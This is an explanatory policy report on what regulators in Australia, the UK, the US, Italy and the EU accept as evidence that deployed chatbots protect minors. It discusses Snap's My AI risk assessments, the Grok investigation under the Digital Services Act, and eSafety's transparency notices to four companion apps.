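# What Regulators Accept as Evidence That a Deployed Chatbot Protects Minors

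## The regulators, their powers and what acceptance means

Since 2023, regulators in Italy, the UK, the US, Australia and the EU have pressed companies that run AI chatbots to account for how they protect minors (people under 18). These chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned to carry on a conversation from very large amounts of text. Nobody can review all of a chatbot's replies before a child sees them, as a censor can review a film, because the chatbot writes each new reply in response to what the child has typed.

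When a provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it trained the underlying model) says its product is safe for a 14-year-old, the regulator has to decide what evidence would show this. The provider might offer a written risk assessment, its own test results, or figures on how few users complained. The regulator might prefer to test the chatbot itself, using an account opened as a 14-year-old. These show quite different things, and which a regulator asks for depends largely on the law it enforces.

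### The chatbots and the harms at issue

A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI, Replika or Nomi, is marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance. An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a general-purpose tool. In practice, their uses overlap. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, 79% had used a chatbot of either type, but only 8% had used a companion. Of the children who had used either type, 54% had done so for what eSafety classed as companion-type purposes, such as getting advice about their health or chatting about their feelings. Even if every companion user was among that 54%, roughly four in five of the children in that group had used only an assistant. A rule that covered only companion chatbots would therefore miss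 most of the behaviour that worries people about companions.

Regulators name sexual content more often than any other harm. It ranges from explicit conversations with a child to material that is illegal for anyone, such as generated images of child abuse. The next is encouragement of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, which eSafety raised when it first questioned companion providers. In eSafety's survey, 3% of the children who had used a chatbot said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. That share is small and based on children's own accounts, but eSafety puts the number of Australian child users at around two million, so 3% would be about 60,000 children.

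Emotional dependence is harder to identify. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, says that chatbots mimic human emotions and intentions and generally communicate like a friend or confidant, and warns that this may lead children and teenagers to trust them and form relationships with them. This can happen without any single message being objectionable, so a filter that examines messages one at a time would probably miss it.

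The same intimacy creates a risk that personal data will be misused. A teenager who tells a chatbot about an illness or a first relationship is also telling the company that runs it. UK data protection law gives information about health and sex life extra protection because it is so sensitive.

### Five regulators, five legal questions

eSafety asks whether a provider took reasonable steps to let people use its service safely. That standard comes from the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government expectations under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. For generative AI, Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, list examples of such steps, among them safety reviews from design through to deployment and systems that detect and stop harmful prompts. To find out what a provider has done, eSafety can issue a transparency notice, a legally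 binding demand for answers to set questions, either once or, as eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains, at regular intervals. A provider that fails to comply with a notice risks penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The larger figure in eSafety's statements, A$49.5 million per breach, belongs to a separate set of enforceable industry codes and standards, the last of which took effect in March 2026.

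The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a provider properly assessed the risks of using people's data before it began. If that use is likely to put people at high risk, UK law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written account of what the company will do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. If the DPIA shows a high residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, the provider must consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO can compel documents with an information notice and order a company to stop using the data with an enforcement notice. For a chatbot, such an order means not offering it to UK users until the company has done an adequate assessment, as the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) explains.

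The FTC enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it typically examines whether what a company told parents and teenagers about its chatbot was true, and whether the company had grounds for saying it. It also enforces a federal privacy rule for children under 13. For research, it can issue 6(b) orders, which compel companies to supply information for studies without a "specific law enforcement purpose". It has used these orders to ask seven chatbot companies how they test for and monitor harm to minors. An unimpressive answer brings no penalty in itself, and the FTC would have to bring a separate case to punish a deceptive claim.

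Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on which the UK rules are based. It has examined a wider set of questions than the ICO did: whether the provider had a lawful ground for using people's data, whether its privacy policy gave them enough information, and whether it checked users' ages. It can demand information, block a service, impose a fine and order a company to comply. It did all of these in the Replika case. The Garante's *AI*, a press release of May 2025, also reports that technical assessments found faults in the age checks then in use.

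The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) against online services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It asks whether the provider assessed and reduced the "systemic risks" of its service. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists negative effects on minors and on mental well-being among those risks. The Commission can request information, hold interviews, carry out inspections and impose interim measures, and *Digital Services Act Decoded #1* puts the fines at between 1% and 6% of a provider's annual turnover. Peers (2026) explains that the Commission can also settle a case by accepting a company's commitments and making them binding.

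The strictest tier depends on size, so a companion service with a few million European users falls outside it however risky it may be. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this tier on 31 August 2026, Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, but it was designated as a search engine. The heavier duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million EU users behind the designation are users of ChatGPT's search function. It is unsettled whether the duties also cover ordinary chat, where a 14-year-old would look for sympathy. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Grok came within reach because it operates inside the social network X, which was already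 large enough, and the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026.

| Regulator | Power to compel evidence | Legal question | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety (Australia) | Transparency notice | Did the provider take reasonable steps to keep users safe? | Published summary of answers; court penalties |
| ICO (UK) | Information notice | Did the provider properly assess the risks to people whose data it uses? | Finding of compliance; order to stop using the data |
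| FTC (US) | 6(b) order, for studies | Was a claim deceptive or a practice unfair? (A study alleges neither.) | Study findings; separate enforcement case |
| Garante (Italy) | Request for information | Did the provider have a lawful ground, inform users and check ages? | Block; fine; order to comply |
| European Commission (EU) | Information request, interview, inspection | Did a very large service assess and reduce its systemic risks? | Binding commitments; fine of up to 6% of turnover |

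The questions differ because the laws behind them protect different things. Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about people, and much of it requires them to think before acting and record their reasoning. A thorough document can satisfy such a duty. Consumer law concerns fair dealing between seller and buyer, so regulators examine the sales claim and whatever supported it. Online safety law is closest to what worries parents, but no legislature can sensibly require that no child ever comes to harm online. The compromise is to require "reasonable steps". The regulator looks at the provider's efforts, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The DSA combines a duty to assess with a duty to act on the assessment. In the version of the law that the Council of the EU published, a provider's compliance officers must ensure that its countermeasures are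 "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the requirement to be effective is a reason to ask about results.

Regulators could assess the same test result differently. Suppose that a provider's testers pose as 14-year-olds and make 500 sexual requests, and that the chatbot refuses 490 of them. The ICO would consider the ten failures only as evidence about the risks of using children's data and whether the DPIA described those risks honestly. The FTC would judge the failures only against the provider's advertising. They contradict a promise that the chatbot never produces sexual content for teenagers, but are compatible with a promise of filters that catch most of it. eSafety could count the test itself as a reasonable step and would then ask what the provider did about the failures. The Commission could ask whether a safeguard that fails one time in fifty is effective for a service with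 tens of millions of users. None of the four regulators would be applying a fixed pass mark or deciding exactly whether the chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old.

### Demanding, receiving, relying on and verifying

Accounts of these cases often say that a regulator "reviewed" a company's safeguards. This can mean that the regulator demanded information, received it, relied on it in reaching a view, or verified it for itself.

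Regulators' demands for information vary in force, which can affect whether a company complies. In Tech Policy Press' *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement*, Matteo Fabbri distinguishes the Commission's simple requests from its requests by decision, which are orders. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was unwilling to share the DPIA for its My AI chatbot when the ICO asked informally, and sent a copy only after the ICO issued an information notice.

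Regulators may receive less than they demand, and the public usually sees even less. eSafety withholds some details from the summaries it publishes. The DSA allows providers to remove confidential material from the public versions of their risk and audit reports, as long as the Commission gets the full text. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a case study of the Commission's investigation of X, calls DSA enforcement "substantially opaque" because so few legal documents on the methods, sources and results of investigations are public. In some European cases, outsiders can therefore find out what the Commission demanded but very little about what followed.

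A regulator relies on evidence when it cites that evidence in its stated reasons. In the Snap case, the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) names a signed witness statement from a senior executive as part of the explanation that the Commissioner accepted, so the ICO relied on that statement. Verification would also require checking the claim independently of the company's word, for instance by testing the product or comparing the claim with records made at the time for another purpose. eSafety states that it "did not conduct technical tests or independent research" to check what the four companion providers told it, and it expects providers to answer truthfully.

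The threat of punishment for false answers partly substitutes for verification. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* notes that a provider may face penalties under the DSA if it fails to give accurate and comprehensive information. But a penalty deters only falsehoods that someone might discover, and it doesn't help when a provider sincerely but wrongly believes its filter works. Because chatbots are so unpredictable, such mistakes may well be more common than deliberate falsehoods.

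### A scale of acceptance

Regulators seldom announce that they find a piece of evidence convincing. What they do with the case gives a rough indication, and the possibilities run from most to least favourable for the provider:

1. A formal finding of compliance: the regulator decides, with reasons, that the provider has met a named legal duty.
2. The lifting of a restriction: the regulator had blocked or limited the service and now lets it resume, often on conditions. The evidence was good enough to end the emergency, though the regulator may still find later that the provider broke the law.
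3. Closure without a finding: the regulator stops, and does not rule either way. It may have been satisfied, or it may have run short of staff or had more urgent cases.
4. Publication without endorsement: the regulator puts the provider's answers before the public and does not vouch for them. It may criticise them sharply, as eSafety did when it announced that popular companion chatbots were failing to protect Australian children.
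5. Rejection: the regulator finds the evidence inadequate or the duty unmet, and may fine the provider or order changes.

Each grade applies only to the question the regulator decided. The Snap decision is a formal finding of compliance, the highest grade, but it covers only two articles of UK data protection law as of 22 November 2023. The Commissioner expressly made no finding on whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally, and the decision did not assess whether My AI gave teenagers good or dangerous advice. Rejections are also limited in scope. The Garante found that Replika had no age checks on 2 February 2023, and separately criticised the checks that Luka, Replika's owner, introduced later.

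Binding commitments and action plans under the DSA do not fit neatly on the scale. When the European Commission accepts one, it accepts a promise about future conduct, which does not mean it is persuaded that the service is safe today. They are closest to closure without a finding, though they sometimes leave much of a case open. The Commission's list of enforcement actions shows that it accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in June 2025, issued preliminary findings against the company on the same day, and fined it €550 million in July 2026.

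Preliminary steps do not belong on the scale. When the ICO issued its preliminary notice against Snap in 2023, it warned against concluding that Snap had broken the law, and seven months later it found no grounds for a final notice. eSafety likewise says that it did not choose four companion providers to question because it thought they were worse than others. The Grok investigation is still at a preliminary stage. The Commission's list, as updated on 6 November 2026, shows that the case was opened but does not show a decision.

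## Written risk assessments: Snap's My AI in the UK and Grok in the EU

Regulators often ask first for a written risk assessment, because the law already requires the provider to have one. In it, the provider lists what could go wrong, rates each risk and explains what it has done to address them. The provider supplies everything in the document, so the regulator must decide how much explanation is enough and whether to check any of it against the product.

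The ICO's decision on Snap's My AI records in unusual detail how one regulator judged a written risk assessment. Snap wrote five versions of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The ICO provisionally rejected the first four, accepted the fifth and published its reasons. The European Commission has a different problem with Grok, the chatbot built into X, because none of X's three published annual risk reports assesses it.

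### How the ICO obtained Snap's assessments

Snap first considered adding generative AI to Snapchat in January 2023. By 27 February it had launched My AI for subscribers to its paid tier, Snapchat+, and on 19 April it opened the chatbot to every UK user. My AI runs on OpenAI's GPT technology. When a user writes to it, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with earlier messages, the user's city if they share it, a label showing whether they are aged 13 to 17, and Snap's guidelines for answering. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and shows an error message if any of them appear.

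Teenagers were overrepresented among My AI's early users. Snap told the ICO that 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had access. They were about 25.5% of the subscribers using Snapchat each day that March. Their share fell to about 13% of monthly users in April, once everyone had access.

In March, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the general release. The ICO then asked informally for answers to eight questions it had published for developers of generative AI, and later for the DPIA. Snap replied that the DPIA was a "live document" and offered to answer the eight questions first.

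On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice demanding every version of Snap's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A week later Snap sent one version, dated that day. It sent three earlier versions on 31 May with parts blacked out, and the ICO had complete copies by 5 June. Snap had removed links to internal documents, which it considered immaterial to the inquiry. It later explained that the documents listed as resources in the DPIAs contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments. On 23 June the ICO told Snap that it was under investigation and issued a second information notice demanding specified documents from those lists.

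The compulsory notice gave the ICO a dated record of Snap's risk assessment. Snap had completed the first version on 24 February, three days before the launch, and the second on 13 April, six days before the general release. The ICO could therefore see what Snap had written before it let teenagers use the chatbot, rather than relying on answers written in May, which would have shown only what Snap thought by then.

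The ICO issued its preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October 2023. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had done a new assessment and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. A Snap spokesperson responded that My AI had been through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before release (PYMNTS, *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*). Snap nevertheless rewrote the assessment and sent the ICO the fifth version on 22 November. The ICO held a hearing in December, asked further questions in January, and dated its decision 21 May 2024. It published the text on 19 June (Boardman, *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*).

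### What changed between the rejected and accepted versions

The ICO provisionally found the four early versions inadequate on every element that UK law requires in a DPIA.

Their most obvious weakness was the risk ratings. Snap had filled in a table with one-word ratings for each harm's likelihood, severity and overall risk, and had given no reasons. The ICO called this assessment "cursory". In the November version, Snap explained its ratings for seven risks. These included harmful or misleading replies, location data that could expose someone to physical danger, and the risk that teenagers might overshare with My AI or rely on it too heavily for emotional support, and end up isolated or lonely. Snap then assessed the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds separately, working through the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services that children use.

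Snap acknowledged from the start that the general risks would be "compounded" for teenagers, but it listed no safeguard specifically for them in the two versions it wrote before the subscriber launch and the general release. It listed several in the November version. Snap assigns each user to an age group using the lower of the user's declared age and the age Snap infers, and OpenAI's model is instructed to answer teenagers appropriately on subjects such as alcohol. A notice on first use tells teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about something My AI has told them. Parents can see in Snapchat's Family Centre whether their child is talking to My AI, and Snap later let them turn it off. Snap also has controls to stop My AI from writing school essays.

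In the early versions of its risk assessment, Snap relied on the first-use notice to tell people not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 it removed this instruction from the notice and left it on a support page, where a teenager would have to look for it. The fourth version, dated 26 May, described the change, but Snap recorded no reason for it. The ICO objected partly because it had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with My AI. Snap rolled out a revised notice in December.

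The early versions of Snap's risk assessment did not clearly describe the sensitive data that My AI would handle, such as information about health, ethnicity or sexuality. To show that My AI was processing data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation, the ICO cited Snap's own "Daily Log of Issues with My AI Responses", which covered April to June 2023. Snap had compiled the log to keep track of problems and had no reason then to exaggerate them, so the log is more convincing than most of what either side wrote for the investigation.

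The November version is also much more precise about data. Snap set out step by step what it sends to OpenAI and what it sends to Microsoft, which supplies advertisements for My AI's replies, and stated how long it keeps each kind of data. In the early versions, Snap had claimed that its policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking the content of conversations, but had not explained the policies. It now specified that employees need approval to read conversations, that the approval expires after a short time, and that Snap logs and audits the access.

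Finally, Snap described alternative safeguards it had considered and explained why it thought each one unnecessary, inappropriate or unfeasible. The early versions had no such discussion. The ICO took the addition as evidence of how far Snap had analysed the risks, which seems right, since a list of only the measures a company adopted does not show what else it could have done. But the published decision does not name the alternatives, so outsiders cannot tell whether Snap rejected something that would have protected children better.

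### One row of the risk matrix

Snap rated its risks with a matrix that the ICO recommends in its guidance. It rated how likely each harm was and how severe it would be, then combined the two into an overall risk level. It then rated the residual risk after accounting for its safeguards.

One risk Snap assessed was that My AI would expose a 13- to 17-year-old to age-inappropriate content, including advertisements. Snap rated the likelihood as "probable" and the severity as "significant", because such content could harm a teenager's safety and wellbeing. Together these ratings made the overall risk "high". Snap then lowered it to "medium" after taking account of its safeguards, including the age label it sends to OpenAI and the information it gives parents in Family Centre. If the residual risk had still been "high", Snap would have been legally required to consult the ICO.

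The ICO's decision gives enough detail to set this row beside three others:

| Risk in the November version | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see age-inappropriate content | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
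| Users of any age share sensitive data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

The residual ratings depend heavily on judgement. The method does not specify how far a given safeguard should lower a rating, and the ICO cites no measurements of this. It would have helped to know, for example, how often My AI gave unsuitable replies to test accounts with and without the teenage label. The effect of Family Centre is also uncertain, because it lets a parent see that a child is using My AI but does not change what My AI writes.

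Even Snap's overall ratings did not follow automatically from its ratings of likelihood and severity. Snap rated both the sharing of sensitive data and age-inappropriate content as probable and significant, yet it called the overall risk medium in one case and high in the other. The ICO reported both results without commenting on the difference. Perhaps Snap used "probable" in one case for the chance that people would share such data, and in the other for the chance that they would come to harm.

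### The rating that Snap called a mistake

In all four early versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated the residual risk to teenagers as high and marked it "accepted". Snap had nevertheless launched My AI without consulting the ICO, which was, on paper, the simplest charge in the case.

Snap's defence was that it had recorded the rating in error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said Snap had decided, in a series of meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023, that its safeguards reduced the risk to children to medium. By Snap's account, someone then recorded the conclusion incorrectly in the first version, and the team failed to notice the mistake there or in the next three. The ICO pointed out inconsistencies in what Snap had told it, and noted that such an important error had survived four rounds of a process Snap described as careful, thorough and rigorous. It still accepted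 the explanation and dropped the charge.

This is a surprising way to weigh the evidence, because records that a company makes before a dispute are usually more reliable than what its executives recall once an investigation has begun, and here four records agreed. The ICO cites no minutes of the February meetings or other documents from the time that support the executive's account. In the ICO's favour, the people who carried out the assessment are best placed to say what they concluded, and by then Snap had replaced the faulty versions with one in which no residual risk was high. The ICO also accepted only that Snap had believed the risk was medium, without finding that it was.

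If Snap's explanation is right and nobody noticed for three months that the DPIA rated the remaining risk to children as high, the people who decided on the launch probably made little use of the DPIA.

### Does the decision reward paperwork?

A critic could fairly object that Snap escaped an enforcement notice by writing a better document. The law requires a DPIA before launch, but Snap completed the one that satisfied the ICO almost nine months after launch, and the ICO never made a final ruling on whether the four early versions met the legal standard. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the "significantly improved" DPIA as the result of continuing discussion between Snap and the ICO, so the regulator in effect helped the company reach the standard.

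The ICO attributed its conclusion to the "significantly greater depth" of Snap's description and analysis. The ICO described no tests of My AI's replies and expressly declined to endorse Snap's conclusions. Snap argued, for example, that people would if anything be "more tentative" about sharing information with My AI than with older online services. But an internal Snap document of April 2023 described My AI as an "AI best friend", and elsewhere in the November version Snap warned that teenagers might overshare. The ICO was satisfied that Snap had considered the question and made no finding on whether its argument was reasonable.

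The ICO bases this restraint on a 2019 High Court judgment about a similar duty that applies to the police. Under that judgment, an organisation carrying out a DPIA must exercise reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry. It fails if it relies on a "demonstrably false" basis or if its work is clearly lacking. A company can therefore be wrong about a risk and still comply. One-word ratings with no reasons fall short of this test, but a reasoned rating may well pass even if it is too optimistic.

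The best reply to the objection is that a regulator can check and enforce a specific document. Nobody could test Snap's early claim that unnamed policies had virtually eliminated a risk. In the November version, Snap committed to sending OpenAI an age label, so an inspector could ask to see the data it sends. Snap also said it keeps the technical data attached to each query for 180 days, or until the user deletes the account, so an inspector could look for older records. The missing warning shows that this can work in practice. Snap had specified where the warning appeared, so the ICO could compare the document with the app, and its decision reproduced the notice as it stood in September and again in December 2023.

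The reply is good on the chatbot's design but much less convincing about results. Snap relied on the age label to make My AI respond to teenagers in a safe and age-appropriate way, but the decision mentions no target for how often this must work. If it failed in one of every twenty conversations, an inspector would have no figure in the decision to hold Snap to.

Specific commitments also protect children only if Snap keeps them. The ICO found the DPIA compliant as of 22 November 2023, but Snap added the revised notice to its app only on 18 December for Apple devices and 22 December for Android. This gap was lawful because a DPIA covers measures a company "envisages". The ICO waited to hear that the notice was in place before issuing its decision, and Snap supplied the dates. The decision does not require Snap to report on how the safeguards perform afterwards.

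Beyond the paperwork, the exercise gave children a clearer notice and parents a way to turn My AI off. But the finding did not bind other regulators, and the FTC later referred a complaint about the chatbot to the US Justice Department.

The ICO wanted other providers to learn from the case. Its *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told the industry to address the data protection risks of generative AI before bringing products to market, and said the ICO would keep monitoring how companies develop and deploy the models. In practice, a provider needs a DPIA of the November standard ready on launch day. The ICO gave Snap time to catch up, but because it published its reasoning, the next company will find it harder to claim that it did not know what was expected.

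### Grok and the assessment missing from X's reports

The DSA requires very large services to assess their risks every year and to carry out an ad hoc assessment before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The ad hoc requirement suits chatbots because a company can add one to an existing platform between annual assessments. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has built Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, including to generate images and to add context to users' posts.

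In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person, including a child, and have Grok generate an image of that person undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Children could appear in these images without ever using Grok, whereas the concern with My AI was about children who talk to the chatbot.

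The Commission sent X a request for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of the year. By then X had answered the request and the Commission was evaluating the reply, according to a spokesman cited in VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*.

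The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the Commission will examine whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission is also examining whether X carried out an ad hoc assessment of Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. An assessment that X wrote after the scandal could not meet that deadline, however thorough it was. The ICO treated Snap's late DPIA as a reason to end its case, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission would accept a late assessment in the same way.

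Vergnolle read X's three public annual reports and found that none mentions Grok as a possible risk. She also examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system". The DSA requires X to assess both, so X should have included Grok. X could still have made a separate, confidential report to the Commission, but the Commission's decision to investigate the point suggests that it doubts whether X did.

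Vergnolle also criticises what X did write. X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. In one report X acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area", meaning that offenders actively try to get round the controls, but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered the controls adequate. X reached this rating without considering a tool that could produce such material on request, though the images Grok later produced do not prove that the rating was unreasonable when X gave it.

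X limited the image tool to paying subscribers after the initial outcry. In January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. But a Commission official said that X had lacked "effective mitigating measures", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. The comment came at the start of a case and carries much less weight than a finding.

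On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the proceedings began, Vergnolle still considered the outcome of the Grok case open. The order to preserve documents expires at the end of December, so the Commission will need to extend it or rely on what it has already collected. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the week of 3 December. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't have to judge a company's risk assessment, although Vergnolle doubts that new rules are a better answer than enforcing the existing ones.

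### How the Commission judges a written assessment

Two recent cases that do not involve chatbots give some idea of the standard X will have to meet. Both are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its recommendation system can lead users into a run of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the fault lay in failing to assess how the system's design might itself create or worsen the risk. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to assess whether features such as remembering a teenager's earlier confidences encourage dependence, rather than only listing banned topics.

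The other case concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on 3 December, the European Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed how severe and how probable the risk was. It also said Meta had paid too little attention to specific tricks that scammers use repeatedly, such as faked endorsements from public figures. The Commission compared Meta's first four annual reports and noted that the risk had remained largely unchanged. It took this as a sign that Meta had not learned from experience.

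The ICO also compared successive versions of a document, but to check whether Snap's reasoning had become more detailed. The Commission used Meta's reports to check whether the problem was getting smaller, which it can do because the DSA requires safeguards to be effective. If the Commission assessed the matrix row on age-inappropriate content the same way, it would probably ask what had happened to teenagers since Snap lowered the rating to medium.

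DSA assessments also receive more outside scrutiny than a DPIA, which UK law does not require a company to publish. The annual reports are public, and outside auditors assess the safeguards that companies describe in them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and have built a searchable library to help people use them. Publication allowed Vergnolle to discover that Grok was missing, but it did not prevent X from leaving Grok out of three reports in a row.

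### ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI does not have to produce a risk assessment of this kind for ChatGPT until January 2027. Because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI could try to assess only search and leave out conversations in which a teenager might ask for advice about self-harm. The Grok case may settle whether it can. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use that case to define a "related system" and to make clear that companies cannot leave out integrated services as they please.

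There is some precedent for dividing a service up. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. My AI appears in Snapchat's chat feed, so Snap might make a similar argument about the chatbot in the EU.

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, raises the same question because it is part of Facebook and Instagram, which already file annual risk reports. The Commission's order to Meta about AI assistants concerns competition. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had banned other companies' assistants from WhatsApp and later charged them fees, and the Commission ordered it to restore their earlier access for up to three years. Meta could comply fully without producing any evidence that its assistant is safe for children.

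Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that designation will also let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. If OpenAI rates a risk to teenagers as medium, researchers may be able to check whether the data supports the rating.

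## Compelled answers: Australia's notices to four companion services

In a transparency notice, the regulator chooses the questions, whereas a company that writes its own risk assessment decides what to include. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to four companion providers: Character Technologies (Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research (Chai) and Chub AI. It published a summary of their answers in March 2026. All four had to report on the same subjects, so readers can compare them, which they cannot do with a single company's DPIA.

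The companies are all fairly small. According to eSafety, Character.AI, the largest, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025. Nomi had a staff of seven. Announcing the notices, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said the companies "must demonstrate how they are designing their services to prevent harm". In practice, eSafety mostly asked for descriptions of their safeguards, which are easier to provide than a demonstration.

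### What eSafety asked

The answers covered 1 July to 30 September 2025. For staff numbers, age checks and AI models, eSafety asked for details as of the last day. The period had ended before the notices went out, so no provider could add a safeguard in October and report it as normal practice. But the findings were more than five months old when eSafety published them, and by then one of the four services had left Australia.

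eSafety asked about three kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, which in Australian law includes text and AI-generated images; material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders; and pornography, including sexually explicit chat with a child. It wanted to know whether each provider screened the data it trained its models on, whether it checked users' prompts, and whether it checked the replies before users saw them. Other questions concerned age checks, staff, enforcement of the terms of service and ways of noticing that a user was becoming distressed.

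eSafety asked separately about known abuse images and new abuse material. Software can recognise a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a database of confirmed ones, but this method cannot detect a scene that a chatbot has just written. To catch new material, a provider needs something like a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) or, more crudely, a list of banned words. The answers about new material are therefore more useful for judging a companion.

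### Counting models

A companion chatbot may run on several AI models. One generates the replies, and others may create images, turn text into speech or detect harmful messages. eSafety asked each provider which models it had in service and which safeguards it applied to them, then published the percentage of the provider's models that had each safeguard. A provider that checked prompts on four of its ten models would have 40% coverage for that safeguard.

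eSafety did not publish the totals, but the percentages suggest that they were small. Chai's and Chub AI's figures would fit nine models each, and Nomi's would fit six. If that is right, Nomi could have raised its coverage by 17 percentage points by adding a filter to a single model.

These are the shares of models on which each provider reported checks for new child abuse material:

| Provider | Prompts checked | Prompts unchecked | Replies checked | Replies unchecked |
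|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 100% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Chai | 33% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Chub AI | 56% | 44% | 0% | 89% |
| Nomi | 67% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

Some rows fall short of 100%, mainly because eSafety excluded models that it would not expect a provider to check, such as those that only read finished text aloud. This makes Chai look worse than it was, because a third of its models were excluded from the question about prompts, and it checked prompts on half of the rest. Chai also used one model hosted by an outside company, and said that this company checked the prompts but not the replies.

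Coverage for self-harm and pornography was lower at two of the services. Nomi checked prompts for them on half of its models and Chub AI on none. Chub AI had no checks on replies for any of the three kinds of content, and relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult material. Character.AI reported classifiers on prompts and replies across all the relevant models. (For Nomi's checks on replies for self-harm and pornography, eSafety's text and chart notes give conflicting figures.)

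The share of models on which Nomi checked prompts can differ greatly from the share of conversations it checked. Nomi did not check prompts for self-harm or pornography on some models, including its proprietary one. If most users were talking to that model, well over half of Nomi's conversations went unchecked. eSafety did not publish how heavily people used each model, so there is no way to tell.

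The percentages also give every kind of check the same weight. Chub AI's 56% for prompts reflects only checks against a list of banned words and phrases, which users can often evade by rewording a request. Character.AI combined word lists with classifiers on most of its models. The answers therefore don't support reading the percentages to mean that Chub AI was a little over half as well protected as Character.AI.

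### Staff, red-teaming and help with self-harm

Character.AI reported 37 people responsible for trust and safety, the work of preventing and dealing with abuse on a service. Sixteen were moderators, including 11 contractors. Chai reported 6.5, and Chub AI and Nomi reported none, though Nomi said its seven employees spent some of their time on safety. The companies counted staff differently. Character.AI included five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, whereas Chai included engineers who spent no more than 40% of their time on it. eSafety thought even 37 was limited for a service with so many users, but did not say how many would be enough.

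All four companies said they did red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output so that its maker can fix the weakness. Character.AI and Chai said they regularly red-teamed every model in service, while Chub AI and Nomi tested only some of theirs. eSafety calls testing every model best practice but accepts that small companies may lack the skills or money for it.

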